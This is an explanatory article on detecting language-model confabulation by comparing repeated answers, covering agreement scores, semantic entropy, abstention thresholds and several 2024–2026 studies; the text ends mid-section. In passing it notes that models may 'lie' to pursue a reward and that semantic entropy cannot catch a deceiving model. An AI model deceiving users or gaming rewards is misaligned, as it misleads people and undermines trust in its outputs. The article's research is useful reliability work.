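# Abstaining or flagging doubt when a language model's answers disagree

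## Confabulation, coherence measures and thresholds

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program randomly draws one and adds it to the text. Because the draws are random, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Often the answers differ only in wording, but sometimes they make different claims, and a user who sees a single answer cannot tell which has happened.

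Researchers use this variation as a warning sign. Their systems ask the model the same question several times, measure how far the answers agree, and withhold the answer when agreement falls below a cut-off. The rule still used to choose that cut-off dates from 1957, when the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a character-reading machine should refuse to name a character. Ashok Agrawala later reprinted Chow's paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

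### Sampling, temperature and agents

A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. At temperature 0, the program skips the draw and always takes the most likely token. The result is called the greedy answer.

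Experiments on disagreement need a temperature above 0, because a model run at 0 will nearly always repeat its answer, whether or not it is right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and compared them with the greedy answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran each task ten times at 0.7. Lower temperatures raise agreement, so readers need to know the temperature to interpret an agreement figure.

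Mehta studied agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop. An agent chooses an action, receives an observation, and chooses the next action based on everything so far. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a flight-booking agent, which asks for the user's ID, looks up records in a database, and at some point must either finalise a reservation or ask more about dates, budget and layovers. The full sequence of steps, tool calls and observations on one task is the trajectory. Mehta's agents had only three tools, for searching document titles, retrieving a text and finishing with an answer, but two runs can still diverge early or reach the same answer by different routes. Anyone measuring agreement among agents therefore has to decide whether to compare the final answers or the actions along the way.

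### Confabulation and its neighbours

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a confabulation as a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, with identical instructions each time, sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D. A blog post with the same title by OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, says more plainly that the model makes something up for "no reason". The test is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

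The model in this example answers correctly on some draws, so a system that refuses the Sotorasib question because the answers disagree will also withhold correct answers it would otherwise have given. This loss appears in every experiment on the subject.

The word "confabulation" comes from psychology and neurology, where it names a memory error. Patients with certain brain injuries, or with Korsakoff syndrome (a disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1), confidently report false memories with no intent to deceive. The term applies only loosely to language models, which have no past of their own to misremember, but they also produce fluent falsehoods without intent to deceive.

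"Hallucination" covers almost any false or unsupported output. Farquhar and colleagues object to such a broad category because errors that look alike to the user can have different causes. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, because it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or because its reasoning fails in a systematic way. Further samples may then repeat the error, and OATML warns users that its method will not catch such errors. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper from April 2026, still uses the narrower term "confabulation" for a form of hallucination in which the model answers without enough knowledge and contradicts itself across repeats.

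A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives every time or nearly every time. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues count an error as consistent only if all 15 samples mean the same thing as the wrong greedy answer. A single deviating sample makes the error "inconsistent", though a user would hardly notice the difference, so the border is partly a convention. Consistent errors are the standing objection to every method that compares repeated answers, because the answers agree.

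### The agreement score and the gate

A coherence measure is any score of how far a model's sampled answers, reasons or actions agree with one another. The two main alternatives are to read confidence off the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, and to ask the model to state its probability of being right, which is called verbal confidence. Oh and colleagues compare the three approaches on access and cost. Many leading models do not consistently expose their token probabilities, while coherence measures and verbal confidence need only the text. Verbal confidence adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but repeated sampling multiplies that cost and can be prohibitively expensive for an agent with a long trajectory.

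The simplest coherence measure is the agreement score, the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer. Mehta writes it for a task x and k independent runs f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) as

s(x) = max over answers a of (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[fᵢ(x) = a]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. If ten runs return "1912" six times, "1911" three times and "1921" once, the score is 0.6. The formula needs some rule for when two answers count as the same, which is easy for years and hard for sentences. Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings, is one response to that difficulty.

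The score is imprecise when there are few runs. With three runs it can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it is at least 1/3 even if every answer is different. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, all three runs will return that answer with probability 0.7³, or about one time in three, and the model will then appear fully certain. Mehta derives a worst-case margin, at 95% confidence, between the measured score and the model's true tendency. The margin for three runs is 0.78, which is too wide to give a useful guarantee. It falls to 0.43 for ten runs and 0.30 for twenty.

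The gate is the rule that turns a score into a decision. It compares s(x) with a threshold τ:

- if s(x) ≥ τ, release the answer;
- otherwise, send an uncertainty signal.

The inequality is reversed for a score that rises with doubt, such as semantic entropy. An uncertainty signal is any output that tells the user the system is unsure. Abstention, which means declining to answer, is the bluntest form. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) also lists hedging, leaving out details and asking a question.

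### Measuring what a gate does

Two numbers describe a gate in use. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the answers it gives. In the notation of Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a system that faces N questions and gives C correct answers and E wrong ones has

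coverage = (C + E)/N and selective risk = E/(C + E).

A system that never answers has zero coverage and undefined risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) traces these terms to work on ordinary classifiers by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010 and by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. It also states that a more selective system can reach a lower risk but answers fewer questions.

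Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. A gate withholds 40 of the answers, and of the 60 that reach the user, 52 are right and 8 are wrong. This reduces the wrong answers from 30 to 8. Withholding 40 answers at random would, on average, keep 60% of both the right and the wrong answers, leaving 42 right and 18 wrong.

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Selective risk |
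|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 70 | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| Gate withholds 40 | 52 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| 40 withheld at random | 42 | 18 | 60% | 30% |

Drawing lots removed 12 wrong answers without any information about which answers were wrong, so a fall in the number of wrong answers is not evidence that a score works. The evidence is the fall in selective risk from 30% to 13%, which reflects the 10 wrong answers the gate removed beyond the 12 expected by chance. Luck is unlikely to explain this difference, because the 18 wrong answers left after drawing lots would vary by only about 2 from draw to draw. The gate also removed 18 right answers, while drawing lots would have removed 28.

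Every gate should be compared with random withholding at the same coverage. Comparisons between two real systems also require equal coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares models trained to abstain with models behind a threshold by adjusting the threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then comparing their risks. For systems that sample repeatedly, the ungated error rate must be calculated from the same answers the gate would release, because a majority vote over several runs can be more accurate than a single run, and that gain comes from the voting rather than the gate.

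The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the gate in the example is treated as a score with just two values, release and withhold, its AUROC is about 0.74.

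A single ranking figure such as AUROC can hide what happens at the threshold where a system will run, so coverage at a fixed error rate is more useful to someone who has to run one. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a test of the small model Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At an error rate of 10%, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions when the score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, but 46.3% when the score came from the model's check of its own answer.

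Calibration is separate from ranking. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but it makes calibrated scores badly wrong. A gate can lower selective risk with good ranking alone, but deriving its threshold from how harmful a mistake would be requires calibrated scores.

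### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That exceeds 0 when p(1 + c) > c, so the rule is to answer only when

p > c/(1 + c).

If a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns (c = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. At c = 3 the bar is 0.75, and at c = 9 it is 0.9. At c = 0 the bar vanishes and guessing always pays, which is how most popular benchmarks grade, according to Kalai and colleagues. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states the same rule from the other end, with a chosen threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t). (Its text gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula yields 3.)

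Applied to the 100 questions, these costs give the following total scores:

| | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| Gate withholds 40 | 44 | 28 | −20 |
| 40 withheld at random | 24 | −12 | −120 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At c = 1 the gate helps only slightly, since it withholds 18 right answers to avoid 22 wrong ones. Below about c = 0.8 it would do harm. At c = 3 it turns a loss into a gain, though even random withholding improves on having no gate, because a system that loses points on average loses fewer when it answers less often. At c = 9 withholding every answer scores better than using the gate, because 87% of the released answers are right and the rule requires more than 90%. Whether the gate is worth using therefore depends on c, which no experiment on the model can determine.

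The rule comes from a 1957 paper by Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, who wanted machines to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques, and to reject a numeral when the signal was ambiguous. The paper assigns a loss w_m to a misreading, w_r to a rejection and w_c to a correct reading. The expected loss is lowest if the machine rejects whenever the probability of the likeliest character is below (w_m − w_r)/(w_m − w_c). If w_m = c, w_r = 0 and w_c = −1, this threshold is c/(1 + c). In a 1970 paper, also included in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Chow points out that rejection always discards some readings that would have been correct. Under the best possible rule, the first rejections reduce errors the most, and each further reduction requires more rejections than the last.

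All of this assumes that p is the true probability. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that Chow's rule determines when to reject if that probability is known, but that it is hard to estimate with deep neural networks. A close estimate is not enough to guarantee the best result. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors.

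An agreement score need not be such a probability, because it measures how often a model repeats itself, and a model can repeat a mistake. Mehta tested four models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and looked at the cases in which all three runs agreed. These cases score 1.0, which would mean certainty if the score were a probability. The agreed answers were right 88% of the time for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, with Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to GPT-5. Some of the shortfall may come from the grading, which matched text strings and rejected some correct answers over spelling. Still, a designer who treated 1.0 as the probability of a correct answer, with c = 9, would release all of these answers and lose an average of about 0.2 points per answer from GPT-5 and 1.7 per answer from Gemini.

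The usual fix is to use questions with known answers to learn how often the model is right at each score. Terven and colleagues did this with 500 trivia questions and a two-parameter curve that converts a raw score into a probability. Their raw score came from the model's judgement of its own answer, but the same step works for agreement. The curve may not fit other kinds of questions. When Terven and colleagues moved their calibrated scores unchanged from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, even their best selector earned fewer points than a system that never answers.

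## Semantic entropy: do sampled answers agree in meaning?

A model that answers in sentences can state the same fact in many ways, so comparing the answers as text strings finds disagreement where there is none. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures their spread over the groups. Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of such methods, still treats semantic entropy as the foundational method.

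Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes, and it is zero when one outcome has all the probability. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings is only 0.33, because the two Paris answers count as one outcome with probability 0.9.

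### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, which they treated as the model's best attempt and graded. They used the other ten only to measure doubt, so none of the reported gains come from majority voting.

The second step is to group the answers by meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the other way round, so the method treats two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. A classifier reads each pair along with the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim, and labels each direction as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model specially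 trained for this task. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, whose labels agreed well with those of human raters. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match.

The third step is to compute the entropy. The version that uses token probabilities starts from the probability of a whole answer s to a question x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers multiply more factors and so look less likely, so the method uses the geometric mean over the answer's N tokens instead:

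p̃(s) = exp[(1/N) · Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | earlier tokens, x)]

Farquhar and colleagues concede that this length correction has little theoretical justification. The probability of each group Cⱼ is its share of the total, and the entropy follows:

P(Cⱼ | x) = Σ p̃(s) over answers in Cⱼ ÷ Σ p̃(s) over all answers

SE(x) = −Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | x) · log P(Cⱼ | x)

The discrete version needs no token probabilities. It sets P(Cⱼ | x) = nⱼ/M, where nⱼ of the M answers fall in group Cⱼ. For ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, it gives

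−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

| Sizes of the groups | Agreement score | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The middle rows have the same agreement score but different entropies, because entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread across meanings. The maximum entropy rises with the number of samples, from 1.61 nats for five answers to 2.30 for ten, so a threshold set for ten answers does not suit five. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the sample size, which puts every score between 0 and 1. With ten answers, an entropy of 0.90 becomes 0.39.

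The token-probability and counting versions can give different entropies for a single question. Suppose three answers have length-corrected probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first two mean the same. The token version weights the two groups 0.875 and 0.125, which gives an entropy of 0.38 nats, while counting gives 0.64 nats. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the group probabilities from both versions on five models and four sets of questions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, and found them almost identical on average. A developer whose provider hides token probabilities therefore loses little by counting answers instead.

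The 2023 formula averaged −log P(Cⱼ | x) over the groups without weighting them by size, so one stray answer counted as much as a large majority. For groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 nats, while the weighted formula gives 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report that the weighted formula works much better in practice, and that software bugs had also made the 2023 results worse.

### The Nature experiments

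Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary-school maths (SVAMP). They removed the background passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. GPT-4 marked each answer against a reference answer.

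The paper compares semantic entropy with three other scores. Naive entropy uses token probabilities but ignores meaning. P(True) shows the model up to 20 solved examples and its own sampled answers, then takes the probability the model gives to its best answer being true. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the answer will be right.

| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 model–dataset pairs |
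|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved as models grew, so it might become more competitive. Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

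To measure the effect of refusing, the researchers ranked the questions by entropy, refused the most uncertain ones and computed the accuracy on the rest. They repeated this at every threshold and summarised the results as the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). Semantic entropy beat the other scores on this measure too. But AURAC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how many correct answers a gate rejects at any one of them, and the headline results do not use a fixed threshold.

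A rough calculation converts AUROC into counts of right and wrong answers refused. In the earlier example, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.79, refusing the 20 most uncertain questions removes about 13 wrong answers and 7 right ones, and selective risk falls from 30% to 21%. Refusing 40 removes about 21 wrong and 19 right, and the risk falls to 15%. With naive entropy's AUROC of 0.69, refusing 40 leaves a risk of about 20%. Semantic entropy is clearly the better score under these assumptions, but at 60% coverage it still refuses nearly one right answer for every wrong one.

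### Testing a biography claim by claim

A biography makes many claims, and two samples may agree on some and not on others. Resampling it sentence by sentence does not help, because the new sentence may describe the person's family where the old one described a profession. Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into questions instead:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
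2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim would answer, without giving away the specific facts.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes the discrete entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Suppose a biography gives a birth year of 1931 and the new answers to one question are 1931, 1931 and 1934. Counting the original claim, the groups have sizes 3 and 1, and the entropy is 0.56 nats out of a possible 1.39. If all three new answers were 1934, the entropy would be the same, because the original claim would form its own group. Without the original claim, those three answers would have an entropy of zero, even though they contradict what the user read.

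The test used GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers labelled the 150 claims by hand and found 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had the highest accuracy until the system had refused 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was narrowly ahead. Since 30% of the claims were false, the system would have to refuse at least that share to catch them all, which falls in the range where P(True) did better.

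The procedure needs 18 extra answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in this set. GPT-4 often declined to answer the generated questions, so the researchers assigned the maximum entropy when more than half the answers contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown". They also relaxed the grouping rule, accepting entailment in one direction if neither answer contradicted the other. Poorly targeted questions were the main source of error.

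### Errors that repeat, and right answers that vary

Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, and neither can any other method that compares repeated answers. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the most dangerous AI failures are confident and systematic ones like these. Kuhn and colleagues add that semantic entropy does not protect against a model that deceives.

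The AUROC of 0.790 in the *Nature* experiments covers every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, so it understates how well the method detects confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this high figure that confabulations made up much of the models' errors. That inference holds for the models and questions they tested, but other questions can give the opposite result. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with five samples per question at temperature 0.7. Mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was 0.58, barely better than guessing. Classifiers that use the model's internal state reached 0.77 to 0.92.

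Token probabilities might catch some of the errors that sampling misses. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time and still assign its tokens low probability. The token version of semantic entropy does not use this low probability as a signal, because it rescales the group probabilities to sum to 1, so a single group always has an entropy of zero.

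Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate questions with more than one right answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven, and kept 131 after a human check. If a model names a different sonata each time, a gate based on entropy would withhold its answers even though they are all correct.

### When the grouping goes wrong

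Every score depends on the entailment classifier. One way it can fail is by separating answers that mean the same thing, which raises the entropy and makes the gate withhold good answers. In an example from the *Nature* paper, some sampled answers said that BSkyB's digital service launched in 1998, and others said 1 October 1998. The classifier treated the year and the full date as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. If six of ten answers gave the full date and four gave only the year, this split would raise the entropy from 0 to 0.67 nats.

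The opposite failure is to merge answers that differ in meaning, which lowers entropy and leaves confabulations undetected. Farquhar and colleagues' system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, even though the difference matters for that question. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, merging the two larger groups cuts the entropy from 0.90 to 0.33.

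How often grouping errors occur depends on the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgements by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a language model grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy, and wordy refusals were the main source of false splits. McCabe and colleagues found lower accuracy on questions with many right answers, where their classifier agreed with a human on 85% of pairs when the answers had several meanings. At that rate, about seven of the 45 pairs formed by ten answers would be wrong. The order of the answers can also matter, because the program compares each new answer with only one member of a group, and a fallible classifier may match A with B and B with C but not A with C.

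Several successors replace the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity. Kernel language entropy gives each direction of a pair 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, then computes an entropy from the resulting network of answers. The BSkyB date and year would score 1.5 out of 2 instead of counting as entirely different. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy also skips the groups. For n answers with pairwise similarity f and a scale factor τ, it is

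SNNE = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(sᵢ, sⱼ)/τ)

McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how well they separated right from wrong answers. Kernel language entropy was among the top three, the nearest-neighbour score came sixth, and both versions of semantic entropy fell between seventh and eleventh. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, warn that the graded scores still depend on the choice of similarity function. Their method keeps the groups but adjusts the answer probabilities according to how unstable they are. It improved AUROC on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

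*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) keeps separate groups but drops the entailment classifier. The method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose lists are close together. Performance declined only slightly, and a developer can inspect the groups more easily.

### The cost of sampling

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, and they consider five samples enough. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers. Comparing all pairs among ten answers would take 45 comparisons. If each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group, groups of 6, 3 and 1 take between 12 and 22 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers. A small classifier needs little computation for each comparison,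 while a large language model used as the judge needs more.

Small samples also bias the score downwards, because they miss rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues used the score from 100 samples to approximate the true value and found that scores from ten samples were too low on average. They borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. It uses the share of answers whose meaning appears only once to estimate the probability that the next answer has a new meaning. In the 6, 3, 1 example that share is one in ten, and a standard form of the correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. Their own variant had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. No correction removes the bias entirely, because no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general (*SENECA*, 2026).

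*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy. The method starts with a prior over how the model spreads its probability across meanings and updates it with each answer. Discrete entropy is zero after either two or ten matching answers, although ten are much stronger evidence. With three possible meanings and a flat prior, the basic Bayesian estimate is 0.78 nats after two matching answers and 0.47 after ten. The full method also uses 200 training questions to estimate how many meanings to expect, and token probabilities to set a minimum probability for each meaning already seen. It also calculates how uncertain its entropy estimate is, so it can stop early on easy questions and draw more answers for hard ones.

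On average this took 59% of the samples that the *Nature* method needed for the same AUROC. The advantage is greatest when samples are few, as the results on TriviaQA with a fixed number of samples show:

| Model | Bayesian, 2 samples | Discrete, 2 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples | Discrete, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.737 | 0.670 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.768 | 0.699 | 0.792 | 0.775 |
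| Mistral Small 24B | 0.682 | 0.638 | 0.691 | 0.688 |

Two other approaches avoid repeated sampling. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state, but on Llama 2 7B it performed worse than methods that need ten times as much computation. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the token probabilities of a single answer. They compute how uncertain the model was at each token, take the mean and the maximum, and compare both with typical values for correct answers. Across ten models and eight datasets, they found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that sample repeatedly. If that result holds more widely, sampling is worth the extra computation mainly when the provider hides token probabilities.

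### Results on newer models

The models Villani and colleagues tested included GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, all from 2025. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) covers Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, also from 2025. In its results, the advantage of grouping answers by meaning depends on the questions. With Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.844 on one dataset, compared with 0.895 for an entropy that ignores meaning. On another dataset, semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.812 compared with 0.763.

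In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), adding two more sources of uncertainty lowered semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.807 to 0.785 on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.804 to 0.707 on Gemma 3 12B. With the added sources, it was still the best of 16 methods on the Gemma model. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy was the most informative single input to a detector that combines many signals, but its AUROC was only 0.595 when used alone.

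## Three gates with a cut-off chosen by hand

Every gate needs a threshold, and the quickest way to set one is to pick a number that looks sensible. The designers of three systems from 2026 did this, for answers about medical images, for questions with and without supporting text, and for a test built on common misconceptions. Unless they fixed the number before seeing the results and then tested it on new questions, a good result may only show that the number suits the questions it came from.

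### Semantic entropy for radiology images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that read images and text. The 706 questions came from two public datasets. VQA-Med 2019 supplied 500 images, each with a question about the type of scan, the plane of the image, the organ or the abnormality. RadDataset supplied 206 CT, MRI, X-ray and angiography images, each with a confirmed diagnosis.

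Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1 and then judged which of its answers meant the same. The researchers graded a separate answer, drawn at temperature 0.1. The filter discarded a question if the discrete semantic entropy of its 15 answers exceeded a cut-off. The researchers tried cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3.

The cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3 are about half and a quarter of the highest possible entropy for 15 answers, which is log₁₀ 15 = 1.18. (The paper uses base-10 logarithms, so 0.3 equals 0.69 nats.) Both are looser than these fractions suggest, because entropy is logarithmic. Half the maximum corresponds to about four (√15) equally common meanings. Fifteen answers in groups of 4, 4, 4 and 3 have an entropy of 0.599 and pass the 0.6 cut-off. Even with the 0.3 cut-off, a question passes if the model gives one answer nine times and a contradictory one six times.

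| Model | Cut-off | Questions kept | Accuracy on these | Right / wrong answers per 100 questions | Right / wrong if withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 706 | 51.7% | 52 / 48 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 | 65.9% | 47 / 24 | 37 / 34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 | 76.3% | 36 / 11 | 24 / 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 706 | 54.8% | 55 / 45 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 | 60.4% | 54 / 35 | 49 / 40 |
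| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 | 68.3% | 48 / 22 | 39 / 32 |

Two of these accuracies differ from the published ones. The paper reports 62.9% for GPT-4o at 0.6 and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at 0.3, but its results for the separate datasets imply 65.9% and 68.3%, as do its stated gains of 14.2 and 13.5 points.

The filter clearly beats random withholding. It worked best on GPT-4.1 with a cut-off of 0.6, where it removed 71 wrong answers and only 9 right ones. On GPT-4o at 0.3, it removed 262 wrong answers but also 110 right ones, and 24% of the remaining answers were wrong. If a wrong answer does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good, it would be better to withhold all of that system's answers, and a wrong diagnosis could easily do more harm than that. Wienholt and colleagues suggest 0.3 for diagnostic support, but they call the work a proof of concept and want a radiologist to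 verify the answers.

Accuracy varied widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. Both models identified the type of scan more than 80% of the time but got only about 13% of the abnormality questions right. For GPT-4.1, the 0.3 filter let through 31 of the 125 abnormality answers, and 28 of those were wrong, so accuracy in this category fell from 12.8% to 9.7%. Most of the 28 errors were consistent or nearly so.

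Much of the gain on VQA-Med may therefore come from screening out one hard category. With GPT-4.1, a rule that refuses every abnormality question and answers the rest would have given 300 right and 75 wrong answers. The entropy filter at 0.3 kept almost the same number of questions and gave 284 right and 89 wrong. With GPT-4o, the rule would have given 278 right and 97 wrong, close to the filter's 283 and 109 at 0.6. The rule was chosen with hindsight, though a small trial would have shown that abnormality questions were hard. Entropy did improve accuracy within the easier categories. For instance, GPT-4o's accuracy on image planes rose from 71.2% to 79.0% at the stricter cut-off.

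With the filter's cut-off at 0.3, GPT-4o answered only 29 of the 206 diagnostic cases. It got 14 right (48.3%), but the gain over its ungated accuracy of 34.0% was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 answered 126 cases, and its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 45.2%.

The cut-offs come from the scale of the score, and the researchers specified their twelve comparisons in advance, so there is little reason to suspect that they tuned the numbers to these questions. But they did not set a cut-off on one group of cases and check it on another. Nor does a cut-off carry over between models, since GPT-4o at 0.6 and GPT-4.1 at 0.3 each kept 499 questions. The researchers recommend recalibrating on held-out data for each model and clinical use. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested a cut-off on held-out data, using yes-or-no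 questions about chest X-rays. They computed entropy from a single pass of MedGemma-4B, and their choice of cut-off held up. At 80% coverage, 3.3% of the answers were wrong.

Wienholt and colleagues estimate that their filter costs about $0.72 per question. The 15 answers cost $0.11, and the 210 comparisons between them cost $0.61 because GPT-4o did the grouping itself.

### An average of three signals

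Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines agreement with two other signals. The system computes three numbers between 0 and 1:

- A is the agreement score over three answers at temperature 0.7.
- P is the overlap in wording between the original answer and the answer to a rephrased question.
- C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the text supplied with the question, or 0 if there is no text.

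The system abstains when the "support deficit", S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3, exceeds 0.55, so an answer passes when A + P + C is at least 1.35.

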